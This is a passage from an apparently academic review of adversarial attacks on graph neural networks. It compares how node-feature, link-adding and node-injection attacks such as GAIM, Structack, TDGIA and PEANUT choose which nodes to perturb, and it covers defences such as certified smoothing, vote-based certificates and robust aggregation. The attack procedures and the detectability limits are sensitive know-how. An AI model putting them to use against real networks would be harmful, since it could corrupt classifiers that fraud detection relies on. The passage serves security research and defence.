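When every node received the same change, attacking the nodes GAIM chose did 2.3 points more damage than attacking those chosen by degree. Fitting the change to each node added another 10.3 points, about four fifths of GAIM's total lead. The split was more even for JKNetMaxpool on Citeseer, where fitting the changes accounted for 6.1 points of GAIM's 10.3-point lead over degree-based selection.

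The ablation doesn't test fitted changes on nodes chosen by degree. If they worked equally well there, an attacker could keep the simple ranking and lose little. If they worked well only on GAIM's nodes, the choice of nodes would explain more of the gain. GAIM picks a node because a fitted change works well there, so testing its nodes with a shared change probably underestimates their value. The paper describes the ablation's shared change only as "analogous to the baselines", so it is unclear whether it was the same change the baselines used. The consistency test can't separate the effects of node choice and fitting either, because consistency affects both the score and the merged change.

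The size of these gains may also depend on the victim model. Ngo and colleagues found that tuning a GCN, instead of using a fixed configuration, changed the measured effect of one standard attack on Cora by up to 15.3 points, but the average ranking of attacks on GCNs barely changed.

### What does full knowledge of the model add?

Finkelshtein and colleagues studied an attacker who controls a single node and wants the model to misclassify one particular victim. It can calculate gradients, either from the model itself or from a close imitation, and it adjusts the node's features in up to 20 rounds until the victim's class changes. The change is therefore fitted to both the attacked node and the victim, and what varies is how the attacker gets its node. These are the accuracies, in percent, of a two-layer GCN:

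| Node the attacker alters | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 68.5 | 78.5 |
| Random node within reach of the victim | 71.5 | 47.7 | 74.3 |
| Node with the largest gradient | 64.4 | 37.5 | 68.5 |
| Victim's neighbour with the fewest neighbours | 61.2 | 34.5 | 66.0 |
| The victim itself | 53.4 | 23.4 | 46.3 |

The choice of node still matters when every change is fitted to its node. On Cora, changing the victim's neighbour with the fewest neighbours did 19.3 points of damage, compared with 9.0 for a random node. Part of this difference comes from being next to the victim, because many of the random nodes were two edges away. *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks* (the 2020 paper) reports that a similar attack succeeded more often when it altered its top-ranked node within two edges of the target than when it altered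 a random one.

On all three citation networks, the rule that uses only the graph also beat the one that uses gradients. Finkelshtein and colleagues suspect that one gradient step is too crude to tell several harmful nodes apart. Neither rule was consistently better with GATs or with GraphSAGE, another common design.

The random-walk theory explains why the graph is so useful for choosing nodes here. In one layer of a standard GCN, a neighbour $i$ has a weight of $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ in the output of victim $j$. The victim's degree is fixed, so the neighbour with the lowest degree has the most influence. A degree cap would therefore hardly hinder an attacker targeting a single victim. An untargeted attacker prefers high-degree nodes, because changing a node with few neighbours can't cause many of them to be misclassified.

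These accuracies are not comparable with GAIM's. Finkelshtein and colleagues attacked each victim separately, with a new altered node and a new change each time, whereas GAIM's 24 altered nodes on Cora had to cause all the errors at once. Finkelshtein and colleagues also trained their GCN on only 140 labelled papers.

*Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) objects that single-node attacks of this kind are unrealistic because editing an existing node requires a high level of access. The same objection applies to GAIM and every selection rule discussed so far.

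### What does the surrogate need?

Unlike the earlier rules, which choose nodes from the edges alone, GAIM also needs the features of every node, the valid range of each feature, and the true classes of enough nodes to train the surrogate. It must train a new surrogate for each task.

This difference was smaller in the 2024 comparison because all the attackers had labels. The proxy GCNs used to set the earlier rules' shared $\epsilon$ also needed features and labels, but only GAIM used labels to decide which nodes to alter. An attacker without labels could still run RWCS and guess at a change, but it couldn't run GAIM.

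*GAIM* doesn't report how many labels its surrogate was trained on. If the surrogate was trained on the whole training split, it had the classes of three fifths of the nodes, as many as the victim model had, and the two models' predictions would tend to match. Other attacks use fewer labels. In *Navigating the Black Box* (2025), for example, the attacker trains its surrogate on the true classes of a small subset of the test nodes and then attacks different ones. How quickly GAIM would weaken with fewer labels is untested.

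### Later attacks without queries

Several recent attacks on GNNs relax the ban on queries or internal data. The closest in form is *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025), in which the attacker compromises a few well-chosen sensors and alters their readings to mislead a model about another sensor, but may also query the model and trains its surrogate on the answers. The attacker in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) may make a limited number of queries. *PEANUT* (2026) uses "restricted black-box" for attacks that may use internal representations or confidence scores, which a strict black-box attacker doesn't have.

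The attack by Gao and colleagues keeps the ban and relies on a surrogate trained on the edges around its targets. They picked 10% of the main type of node at random as targets. For each target, the attacker swapped up to three edges for others of the same kind, keeping the target's degree the same. On ACM, a graph of research papers, this changed the predicted class of 84% of the targets that a graph transformer had classified correctly, compared with about 32% for random swaps. Across three datasets, five models and three limits on the number of swaps, the attack had the highest average success rate in 41 of 45 comparisons.

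Those comparisons didn't include GC-RWCS, InfMax or GAIM. Gao and colleagues also attacked each target separately and undid the changes before the next, so their method finds what to change around a given node but not which few nodes would damage the whole graph if perturbed.

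## Which nodes matter when the attacker adds links or new nodes?

An attacker who adds links does best by choosing the nodes with the fewest neighbours, whereas the rules for changing features mostly favour nodes with many, up to whatever cap the attacker faces. *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) bases an attack on this finding. Its attacker sees the graph's edges but not the features, the classes or anything about the model. This is a poisoning attack, in which the attacker adds links before the model trains to lower accuracy across the whole graph.

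### How Structack chooses pairs

The attacker may add $k$ edges between any nodes it likes. The procedure is:

1. Score every node by its centrality, for example its degree or PageRank, and take the $2k$ lowest.
2. Put the $k$ least central of these nodes in one group and the other $k$ in a second group.
3. Calculate how similar each node in the first group is to each node in the second, using only the graph.
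4. Pair off the two groups so that the total similarity is as small as possible, and link each pair.

Hussain and colleagues tried three measures of similarity. The first is the length of the shortest path between two nodes, with a longer path meaning less similarity. The second, Katz similarity, counts all the paths between them and gives shorter ones more weight. The third divides the graph into communities and uses the density of edges between the two nodes' communities.

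Step 4 uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one matching. Linking the most distant pair first can produce a smaller total distance. Suppose $p_1$ is 6 steps from $q_1$ and 5 from $q_2$, while $p_2$ is 5 steps from $q_1$ and 1 from $q_2$. Linking $p_1$ to $q_1$ leaves $p_2$ with $q_2$, for a total distance of 7. The Hungarian algorithm links $p_1$ to $q_2$ and $p_2$ to $q_1$, for a total of 10.

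In the accuracy tests, $k$ was 5% of the number of edges. The version of Cora used in these tests has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, so the attacker can add 253 links. These have 506 endpoints, so the attack reaches about a fifth of the nodes. On Polblogs, a network of political blogs, the attacker can add 835 links. The procedure would need 1,670 different nodes for these, but the graph has only 1,222, so some nodes must receive more than one link.

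### Why a link does most at nodes with few neighbours

The argument starts from a standard GCN without ReLU. If $u$ and $w$ share an edge, the influence of $w$'s features on $u$'s output after $L$ layers is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_w}} \sum_{\text{paths}} \ \prod_{i=1}^{L-1} \frac{1}{d_{v_i}}$$

The sum covers every path of length $L$ between the two nodes, and $v_1, \dots, v_{L-1}$ are the nodes along the way. The factor in front of the sum shrinks as the degree of either node grows. Hussain and colleagues conclude that low-degree neighbours influence a node more than high-degree ones, mainly because of the GCN's degree normalisation.

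This leaves out the sum, which can grow with degree because well-connected nodes tend to have more paths between them. But for a new link between distant nodes, the sum strengthens the conclusion. With two layers and no shared neighbours, there are only two paths from $u$ to $w$. The walk can stay at $u$ and then move to $w$, or move to $w$ and then stay there. If both nodes have degree 3 with the link added, each has an influence of 0.22 on the other. If both have degree 21, the influence is 0.0045, about a fiftieth as much.

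Under plain averaging, a neighbour's degree doesn't affect its weight. But an added link changes the averages at both ends, so the attacker would still want both nodes to have few neighbours.

The argument for linking distant nodes is less formal. GNNs work well when nodes in the same community tend to share a class, and short paths usually connect nodes in the same community. A link between distant nodes therefore probably joins two communities and mixes data from different classes. This reasoning would not apply to a graph in which linked nodes usually differ in class.

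Hussain and colleagues tested both ideas on five graphs by adding 5% more edges and training a GCN on the result. To test the first, they divided the nodes into ten equal groups by degree and added random links between each pair of groups in turn. Accuracy fell most when both groups had low degrees. To test the second, they repeatedly picked a random node, sorted the others into ten groups by distance from it, and linked it to a random member of one group. Links to more distant groups lowered accuracy more.

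### Why feature attacks and link attacks want different nodes

Hussain and colleagues contrast their finding with the 2020 paper by Ma and colleagues, who look for nodes with high importance scores. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The table compares a node of degree 2 with one of degree 20 in a single layer of a standard GCN, assuming all their existing neighbours have degree 4.

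| | Degree 2 | Degree 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature change: influence on each neighbour | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Feature change: total influence, including on itself | 0.85 | 2.17 |
| New link between two nodes of this degree: influence of each on the other | 0.33 | 0.05 |

The better-connected node has less influence on each neighbour but more in total, and the column sums measure that total. A new link directly changes only the two nodes it joins, and one more entry barely changes a node that already averages over 20.

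Further layers pass the change on to the endpoints' neighbours, but this doesn't give well-connected nodes the same advantage. An endpoint with many neighbours passes the change to more nodes, but that change is smaller to begin with.

Another advantage of feature changes is that the attacker can make them stronger. A link between existing nodes can only mix in features that are already in the graph, so an attacker who wants more damage needs more links. On Cora, Structack's 253 links caused roughly 120 extra errors if the test nodes are typical, or about one for every two links. In the 2020 tests with the 10% cap, GC-RWCS caused about 190 extra errors in a GCN by altering 27 nodes, or about seven per node. The comparison is rough because the feature attack took its perturbation from the victim's gradients, while the link attack's victim trained on the altered graph, with only 10% of the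 nodes labelled.

The formula above describes a model with fixed weights, but training on bad links can also change the weights. The tests measure both effects together, so they don't show how much damage the same links would do to a model already trained on the clean graph.

Structack chooses the least connected nodes, so an attacker limited by a degree cap could often reach them. But it needs many nodes and the freedom to link any pair. An attacker who controls only 27 nodes could make 13 separate pairs, and going beyond those nodes would require links that other people may have to accept. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker may not be able to link whichever two nodes it chooses.

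### Accuracy, cost and detectability

The table shows a GCN's accuracy, in percent, after each attack changed 5% of the edges. The version of Structack shown ranks nodes by degree and pairs them by community.

| Attack | Information besides the edges | Citeseer | Cora | Cora-ML | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 71.9 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| Random links | None | 72.6 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 83.6 |
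| Structack | None | 71.9 | 78.5 | 80.1 | 75.7 |
| DICE | Classes | 70.6 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Metattack | Features, some classes | 69.2 | 76.8 | 80.0 | 77.0 |
| MinMax | Features, some classes, model parameters | 69.0 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 85.0 |
| PGD | Features, some classes, model parameters | 63.8 | 75.2 | 80.2 | 83.3 |

DICE removes links within classes and adds links between them. The other three informed attacks use optimisation to decide which edges to change.

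Structack's results depend heavily on the graph. On Polblogs, it did more damage than every informed attack in the table, and on Cora-ML it roughly matched the best of them. On Cora, it lowered accuracy by 2 points more than random links did, but did less damage than Metattack and PGD. On Citeseer, it had almost no effect, while PGD lowered accuracy by 8 points. The claim in *Structack* that the attack performs comparably to informed attacks is therefore fair for some graphs but not for Citeseer.

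The choice of nodes mattered more than how the attacker paired them. Hussain and colleagues compared 24 combinations of centrality and similarity, including random choices. Selecting nodes by degree or PageRank and pairing them at random did better than half of the other combinations. Careful pairing probably added little because two random papers from Cora's seven subject areas usually differ in class anyway.

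Structack's main advantage is speed. On Cora, the version in the table took 3 seconds, compared with nearly 8 minutes for Metattack and 12 for PGD. On Pubmed, it took less than 2 minutes, while PGD took 26 hours and Metattack had not finished after three weeks. The informed attacks ran on CPUs there because they needed more memory than the GPU had. The seven best combinations did not differ significantly in damage, so an attacker can use the fastest. Betweenness, for example, takes over five hours to calculate on Pubmed and brings no clear benefit.

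Structack is also easy to detect. Hussain and colleagues called an attack unnoticeable if a statistical test could not distinguish the altered graph from the original by the nodes' degrees and how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other. On Cora, most versions of Structack passed only when they added at most 38 links, or 0.75% of the number of existing edges. Random links passed up to 2.5%, and PGD up to 7.5%. Structack gives so many of the least connected nodes an extra neighbour that the low end of the degree distribution shifts.

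On all five graphs, the limit for Structack was 1% or lower, so the attacks in the accuracy table, which changed 5%, would have failed the test. An attacker who stayed below the limit would presumably do much less damage. But detection would be harder in practice, because the test compares the graph with a clean copy. As Hussain and colleagues point out, real networks constantly gain and lose edges, and the test doesn't account for natural growth.

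### Where should a new node attach?

An attacker who injects nodes can give each new node strong features, as in a feature attack, and also choose which existing nodes to link it to, as in an attack that adds links.

Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, rank attachment points by a score that, like Structack, favours nodes with few neighbours. For a target $v$, the first part of the score is

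$$\lambda_v = \frac{k_1}{\sqrt{d_v \, d}} + \frac{k_2}{d_v}$$

where $d$ is the largest number of links an injected node may have, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ set the balance between the terms. The first term is the weight that a standard GCN would give the injected node, and the second is the weight under plain averaging. The attacker doesn't know which design it faces, so the score combines the two. With $d = 100$ and $k_1 = k_2 = 1$, a target of degree 2 scores 0.57 and one of degree 50 scores 0.03.

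The attacker also trains a surrogate, a GCN, on the known classes of the training and validation nodes. The attacker then multiplies $\lambda_v$ by a factor that rises with the surrogate's confidence in the class it originally predicted for $v$. The attacker injects nodes in batches and recalculates this factor after each batch. If an earlier batch has changed the surrogate's prediction for a target, the confidence in the original class drops and the target moves down the ranking. This reduces the same kind of waste that GC-RWCS avoids by clearing rows, although TDGIA needs a surrogate.

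The main test used a citation graph of 659,574 papers from KDD-CUP 2020, where hundreds of teams competed to attack and defend GNNs. TDGIA lowered the weighted accuracy of the 12 best defence entries from 68.6% to 60.5% by injecting 500 nodes, while the best attack submitted to the competition lowered it to 64.9%. Zou and colleagues report that choosing attachment points by this score nearly doubled the damage compared with spreading the links evenly or at random.

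The attacker could add many links, though. Each injected node could have 88, for a total of up to 44,000 links to 50,000 target papers. Even an attacker who spread its links evenly could reach most targets once, so TDGIA's ranking mainly determined which targets got several links and which got none. The result is weaker evidence about an attacker who can add only a few links.

For that attacker, low-degree targets may not always be best. Suppose a new node has a single link to $v$, the model averages over two layers, and $v$'s other neighbours all have degree 4:

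| | $v$ had degree 2 | $v$ had degree 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the new node on $v$ | 0.28 | 0.026 |
| Influence on each of $v$'s other neighbours | 0.083 | 0.012 |
| Number of those neighbours | 1 | 19 |

If a node flips only at an influence of 0.1 or more, only the link to the low-degree target can flip one. If more extreme injected features lower that threshold to 0.01, the link to the low-degree target flips two existing nodes and the other link flips 20. The best attachment point therefore depends on the strength of the features, just as the best set of altered nodes does. TDGIA keeps injected features within a fixed range so that defenders can't easily filter them out, and this limit makes low-degree targets a more natural choice.

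### Attacks on chosen victims

Other injection attacks target particular nodes, so the attacker may not be able to choose the victim. However, *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) notes that existing attacks mostly target low-degree nodes because these are less robust. The paper's own attack considers the victim and its direct neighbours, but no nodes further away, on the grounds that influence weakens with distance.

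In *Navigating the Black Box*, the attacker uses a large language model to write the text of each injected node, such as a fake product title, and normally links the node only to the victim. The choice of attachment point matters only in an indirect version of the attack, which forbids that link. In that version, the attacker runs GNNExplainer on its surrogate model to estimate which nodes the victim's prediction depends on most, then links the injected node to those.

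With five injected nodes per victim on a graph of fitness products, the indirect attack changed the predictions of 32% of the victims, while random text attached to random neighbours changed 22%. On a graph of history books, the figures were 19% and 18%. The paper takes these results as evidence that GNNExplainer chooses good positions, but the two attacks also used different text. When both could attach directly to the victims on the fitness graph, their success rates were 73% and 33%, so better text alone may explain the smaller gap in the indirect test. Losing the direct link cut the first attack's success rate on that graph from 73% to 32%.

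*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* presents TIRBA, an attack that always links the injected node to the victim first. If the attacker may add more links, a learned rule scores each candidate using the victim, the candidate and the injected node's features. TIRBA learns from the class scores the model returns to its queries. In tests with one injected node and one link per victim, it raised a GCN's error rate on Cora from 19.8% to 63.8%, while a random injection raised it to 23.7%.

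With only one link, there was nothing for the learned rule to decide, so that result reflects TIRBA's choice of features. In a separate test, errors rose with the number of links and then levelled off. Extra links therefore help the attacker, but this test doesn't show that the learned rule places them better than random placement would.

### Attacks on the whole graph that use queries

Ma, Trivedi and Koutra (2026), in *GRAPHTEXTACK*, search for attachment points by trial and error. Their targets are GNNs that take their features from a language model's reading of each node's text. The attack starts with a set of random candidates, each of which specifies a new node's links and how to generate its text. It scores each candidate by

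$$\text{fitness} = \alpha \cdot (\text{change in the model's confidence}) + \beta \cdot (\text{influence on the whole graph})$$

The attacker keeps the best candidates, combines parts of them, makes random changes and scores the results again. After several rounds, it injects the best-scoring candidate and repeats the search for the next node, because each injection changes the graph. It draws the number of links per node from the graph's own degree distribution, so that new nodes don't stand out.

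The attack needs no surrogate, but it must query the target model to measure confidence. It did significantly more damage than 12 other attacks across five datasets and two models, Ma, Trivedi and Koutra report. Since the search chooses links and text together, this result doesn't show how much the choice of links contributed. Ma, Trivedi and Koutra argue that both matter, because attacks that changed only the text typically lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

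*PEANUT* replaces the search with a formula. Its attacker queries the model once and reads the class scores of every node. By default, the injected nodes have no features, and they disrupt the model by creating two-step paths between the existing nodes they link to. In a two-layer linear GCN, the outputs change by $BB^T X \Theta$, where the matrix $B$ holds the weights of the new links and $\Theta$ holds the model's weights.

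For a fixed total size of $B$, the largest change comes from making every column of $B$ proportional to the dominant eigenvector of $(X\Theta)(X\Theta)^T$. The attacker doesn't know $\Theta$, so it uses the class scores $Z$ in place of $X\Theta$ and takes the dominant eigenvector of $ZZ^T$. Each entry of $ZZ^T$ compares the scores of two nodes, and is large if both have large scores that follow the same pattern. The rule gives the heaviest links to nodes with large scores in the pattern that dominates the graph.

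This maximises the change in the model's outputs, not the number of errors, so it has the same weakness as RWCS. The table shows how many points of accuracy a linear GCN lost for each way the attacker set the link weights.

| Dataset and number of injected nodes | Eigenvector rule | Random weights | Weights by degree | Weights by betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 1% | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
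| Cora, 5% | 41.6 | 33.3 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Citeseer, 1% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Citeseer, 5% | 8.9 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Pubmed, 1% | 6.3 | 7.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Pubmed, 5% | 35.5 | 29.4 | 20.8 | 0.3 |

With 1% injected nodes, random weights did slightly more damage than the eigenvector rule on all three graphs. With 5%, the eigenvector rule did more, but random weights still did 72% to 83% as much damage. Most of the damage thus comes from the links themselves. A person with a new account could not create such links, because they have fractional weights and connect each injected node to at least about half of the graph.

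Giving the heaviest links to well-connected nodes did much worse than assigning weights at random in all six rows. This fits the idea that a new link changes such nodes least. The comparison is confounded, however, because the random version gave each injected node different weights, while the degree version gave them all the same ones. With 10% injected nodes on Pubmed, though, weighting by degree did better than both the random weights and the eigenvector rule.

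### What is left without queries?

*Navigating the Black Box* and the TIRBA paper both describe their setting as strict black-box, but only the first attack works without querying the model. The table shows what each attack uses to choose links and what an attacker could still do without query access.

| Attack | Basis for choosing links | Without queries |
|---|---|---|
| Structack | Edges | Works unchanged |
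| TDGIA | Degrees and a surrogate trained on known classes | Works unchanged |
| Attack in *Navigating the Black Box* | A surrogate trained on a few known classes | Works unchanged |
| GRAPHTEXTACK | The model's predictions | Cannot score its candidates |
| TIRBA | The victim first, then a rule learned from class scores | Can still link to the victim, but cannot learn features or further links |
| PEANUT | Class scores from one query | Can fall back on random weights |

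The neighbourhood-based attack from 2025 also depends on queries. An attacker could train a surrogate model and query that instead, but would then need labels.

Of the three attacks that work unchanged, only Structack needs no labels. TDGIA's $\lambda_v$ depends only on degrees, so an attacker without labels could rank targets by $\lambda_v$ alone and choose the injected features from domain knowledge. It is unclear how well this would work, because the test in which TDGIA's ranking nearly doubled the damage also used the surrogate's confidence.

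An attacker who uses $\lambda_v$ would need to know less about the graph than one who uses RWCS or InfMax. Those rules are based on walks of several steps, so they require knowledge of the surrounding edges, while $\lambda_v$ requires only the number of neighbours each target has. Many social networks show that number on a user's profile.

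## What limits the damage from a few attacker-held nodes?

An altered node can change another node's predicted class only if its message reaches that node along a short walk and with enough weight. A defender can limit how much features can change, reduce the weight given to any single neighbour, or block some messages. Unlike the attacker, the defender also knows the model's weights and predictions.

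### Limiting features and weights

Take an averaging GCN and suppose that the attacker can move each altered node's features by at most a distance $B$. The earlier upper bound on the Jacobian then limits how far any prediction can move. If $\|W^{(l)}\|$ is the largest factor by which $W^{(l)}$ can stretch a vector, the logits of node $j$ move by at most

$$\|\Delta H_j\| \le t_j(S) \, B \prod_{l=1}^{L} \|W^{(l)}\|$$

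where $t_j(S)$ is the total influence of the attack set on node $j$. This holds for changes of any size, unlike the first-order approximation behind RWCS. One class's lead over another can shrink by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times this amount, so a prediction with a larger lead is safe.

For example, changing 28 word features by 1 each, as in the 2020 tests on Cora, moves an attacked node by $\sqrt{28}$, or about 5.3. Changing them by 10 each moves it by 53. If the product of the weight norms is 1 and the total influence on a node is 0.1, that node's lead shrinks by at most 0.75 in the first case and 7.5 in the second. A node with a lead of 2 is therefore guaranteed to be safe only from the smaller change. Rejecting any word feature other than 0 or 1 would prevent the larger change without changing the model.

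*Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound on the probability that a feature change of limited total size moves a standard GCN's output by more than a chosen amount. The bound grows with the norms of the model's weight matrices and with the total weight of the walks from each node. Because a standard GCN's mixing matrix is symmetric, these walk totals are column sums like those an attacker would use to rank nodes, but for walks one step shorter.

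Abbahaddou and colleagues' defence, GCORN, keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, so they roughly preserve vector lengths. Shrinking all the weights would also lower the bound, but it would shrink the predicted class's lead over the others equally and so protect nothing. They report that GCORN outperformed existing defences against feature attacks. The bound doesn't help against an attacker who can write arbitrarily large feature values, because it then exceeds 1 and no longer restricts a probability.

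### Blocking messages at random

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a particular prediction. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, give one for attackers who can rewrite all the features of several nodes. The defended model classifies a target node $v$ as follows:

1. Delete each edge with probability $p_d$.
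2. With probability $p_a$, replace all of a node's features with a fixed vector learned in training. Do this independently for every node.
3. Run the GNN on the result and record the class it gives to $v$.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 a few thousand times and return the most common class.

Let $\Delta$ be the probability that at least one message from an altered node reaches $v$ in a random run. If no such message arrives, the attack has no effect on that run. The attack can therefore raise or lower the probability of any class by at most $\Delta$. If $p_1$ is the probability of the leading class and $p_2$ that of the runner-up, the prediction cannot change as long as

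$$p_1 - \Delta > p_2 + \Delta$$

For a single altered node $w$ other than $v$, the probability is at most

$$\Delta_w = \left[1 - \prod_{q} \left(1 - (1 - p_d)^{|q|}\right)\right](1 - p_a)$$

The product is over every path $q$ from $w$ to $v$ that repeats no node and has no more edges than the model has layers, where $|q|$ is the number of edges in $q$.

In one test, Scholten and colleagues deleted each edge with probability $p_d = 0.31$ and masked each node's features with probability $p_a = 0.794$. If $w$ is a neighbour of $v$ and the two have no neighbour in common, a message from $w$ reaches $v$ when the edge survives and the features of $w$ are not masked, so $\Delta_w = 0.69 \times 0.206 = 0.142$. If $w$ is two edges away and only one path joins it to $v$, both edges must survive, so $\Delta_w = 0.69^2 \times 0.206 = 0.098$. The leading class must be ahead by more than $2\Delta_w$,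 which is 28.4 percentage points for the neighbour and 19.6 for the more distant node.

For several altered nodes, $\Delta$ is at most $1 - \prod_i (1 - \Delta_i)$. The table shows how many altered nodes the certificate covers in a two-layer model with these settings.

| Position of the altered nodes | $\Delta$ for one node | Nodes tolerated if the vote is 80% to 15% | Nodes tolerated if the vote is unanimous |
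|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of $v$ | 0.142 | 2 | 4 |
| Two edges away, one path each | 0.098 | 3 | 6 |
| Two edges away, two paths each | 0.149 | 2 | 4 |

The values that the attacker writes into the features don't matter, nor does the rule it used to choose its nodes. This generality comes from the pessimistic assumption that any message that arrives changes the prediction, even if it makes up only a hundredth of the target's average.

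The certificate also assesses each target separately and assumes the attacker's nodes are where they would harm that target most. If the defender only hides features and deletes no edges, protecting a target against 27 altered nodes within its reach requires $p_a^{27} > 0.5$, which means hiding the features of more than 97% of nodes. But 27 nodes cannot be close to every target in Cora at once. Scholten and colleagues suggest combining their method with collective certificates, which assess all targets together. A degree limit could also help, because the defender could exclude from the worst case any node it knows the attacker cannot reach.

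### What interception costs

With the settings above, a smoothed GAT classified 79% of test nodes correctly on Cora-ML, a version of Cora with 2,810 papers. Hussain and colleagues' ordinary GCN reached 85.1% on a dataset also called Cora-ML, but it trained on about twice as many labelled nodes, so the difference is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost to smoothing. On ogbn-arxiv, a much larger citation network with 40 classes, a smoothed GCN reached only 53%.

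Scholten and colleagues measure protection by the certified ratio, the share of test nodes whose predictions provably cannot change when the attacker alters a given number of nodes. With $p_a = 0.85$ and no edge deletion, the ratio is zero for five or more altered nodes, however confident the model is, because $0.85^5$ is less than a half. The ratio also includes wrong predictions that an attack cannot change, so it overstates how accurate the model would remain under attack.

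Removing about 8% of the edges from Cora-ML before classification significantly raised the certified ratio for attacks from two edges away, while clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) stayed at 80%. This assumes that the attacker acts after the edges are removed and can't influence which ones are chosen.

GATs gave the best balance of accuracy and protection, although they had been the most fragile models in several of the attack tests. These findings are compatible because the certificate requires a model that still classifies well when most of the features are missing, and does not account for how much weight the model gives to an altered neighbour. Scholten and colleagues suspect that a GCN's degree normalisation works poorly under random edge deletion.

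The 79% model also has a skip connection, which feeds each target's own unhidden features directly into its prediction. This improves accuracy but removes the guarantee for any target the attacker controls. That matters little in an untargeted attack, because most of the errors occur at nodes the attacker never altered. But it means the guarantee doesn't cover a fraudster who edits their own profile to avoid detection.

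### A guarantee without random sampling

Scholten and colleagues estimate the voting probabilities by sampling, so their certificates hold with 99% confidence. Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, count a fixed set of votes instead, and their guarantee involves no chance of error. It also covers edge changes and added or deleted nodes. The stronger of their two versions works in four steps:

1. Assign each node to one of $T$ groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that scatters nodes among the groups.
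2. Treat each edge as two one-way links, one in each direction.
3. Build $T$ subgraphs. Each contains all the nodes and their features, but only the links that lead out of the nodes in one group.
4. Classify the target in every subgraph and return the class with the most votes.

An altered node can send messages only in its own group's subgraph, so it can change at most one vote for any other node, however many neighbours it has. An attacker with 27 nodes can therefore change at most 27 votes. If a class wins by 250 votes to 100, it still leads after 74 votes change.

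The weaker version divides the edges among the subgraphs instead, so each altered node can change up to one vote per edge. Altering 27 nodes with nine neighbours each could change up to 243 votes. A degree limit strengthens this version but makes no difference to the other.

Li and Wang report that about 70% of test nodes kept a correct prediction against any 200 changes, which is more than the 197 nodes an attacker may alter on Pubmed in the earlier tests. The method can never certify more than half as many changes as there are votes, so this result needs at least 400 subgraphs. (The default that the paper states for node classification, 30, would allow only 15 changes, and may have been swapped with the 300 it gives for classifying whole graphs.)

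With so many subgraphs, the model hardly uses the graph. A paper in Li and Wang's version of Cora-ML has 5.6 neighbours on average. A node with six neighbours receives messages in at most six of the 400 subgraphs, and in the rest the model classifies it from its own features alone. An attacker that alters other nodes' features without adding links can change at most six votes, even if it controls every other node in the graph.

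The clean accuracy suggests that features alone predict labels fairly well on these datasets. With a GCN as the base model, accuracy fell from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML and from 86% to 82% on Pubmed. The drop could be much larger where the links carry most of the information, as they may in fraud detection. To avoid a similar problem in their own tests, Scholten and colleagues held test nodes out of the training graph. Otherwise, a model could memorise a GNN's predictions, ignore the graph afterwards and still appear accurate and robust.

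The guarantee also has a gap for nodes the attacker holds. The theorem covers every target node, but its proof relies on an altered node affecting other nodes only within its own subgraph. The altered node's own features appear in all $T$ subgraphs, so the attacker can change every vote about that node. Li and Wang's motivating example is a fake user who edits their profile to escape detection, and the guarantee doesn't protect against that edit.

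The table compares what the three guarantees cover. All three cover only attacks on a trained model, so they don't apply to attacks like Structack, which adds links before training.

| Basis of the guarantee | Feature changes | Edge changes and new nodes | Limit on the attack | Covers the altered node itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded weights | Yes | Edge changes, in a separate bound | Total size of the change | Yes |
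| Random interception | Any change to whole nodes | Node changes only if the defender knows the links involved | A few nodes near each target | Only without the skip connection |
| Votes over one-way subgraphs | Any change to whole nodes | Yes | Half the lead in votes | No |

### Averages that resist outliers

Robust aggregation replaces the mean inside each layer with an average that extreme values cannot easily move, such as the median. Suppose a node's neighbourhood contains the values 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. If an attacker changes one of the 2s to 52, the mean jumps from 2 to 12, but the median stays at 2.

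*Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020) adapted this idea to GNNs with the Soft Medoid, a weighted average in which vectors far from the rest of the neighbourhood count for less. It requires the distance between every pair of neighbours, which means 4,950 distances for 100 neighbours. Geisler and colleagues replaced it with the Soft Median, which takes the median of each coordinate and weights every vector by its distance from that point, so 100 neighbours need only 100 distances. A temperature setting controls how sharply the weights fall with distance, and at very high temperatures the Soft Median becomes the ordinary mean.

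Both methods have a breakdown point of one half, so an attacker must control about half of a neighbourhood before it can push the result arbitrarily far. This protects large neighbourhoods better than small ones. In the 12-node graph, an attacker would need four of the seven nodes in $a_1$'s neighbourhood, but $y_1$'s neighbourhood contains only $b$ and $y_1$ itself, so altering $b$ is enough. Such cases are common in Citeseer because its papers have fewer than three neighbours on average.

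The breakdown point also doesn't measure the effect of moderate changes. A neighbour whose altered features look like those of an ordinary paper on another subject isn't an outlier, so it keeps most of its weight. GAIM keeps every feature within its valid range, so robust aggregation may protect less against it than against a shared $\epsilon$ with extreme values. Unlike the certificates, robust aggregation alone doesn't guarantee that any prediction will stay the same.

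### Have these defences faced the attacks?

No one appears to have published a test of GC-RWCS, InfMax or GAIM against any of these defences. For the two voting certificates, such a test would mainly show how much they understate robustness, because a guarantee that covers a change holds whichever nodes the attacker chooses. Scholten and colleagues cite the 2020 attack by Ma and colleagues as a realistic threat but evaluate their defence by its certificates. The lack of a test matters more for robust aggregation and GCORN, because their practical value depends on how they perform against particular attacks.

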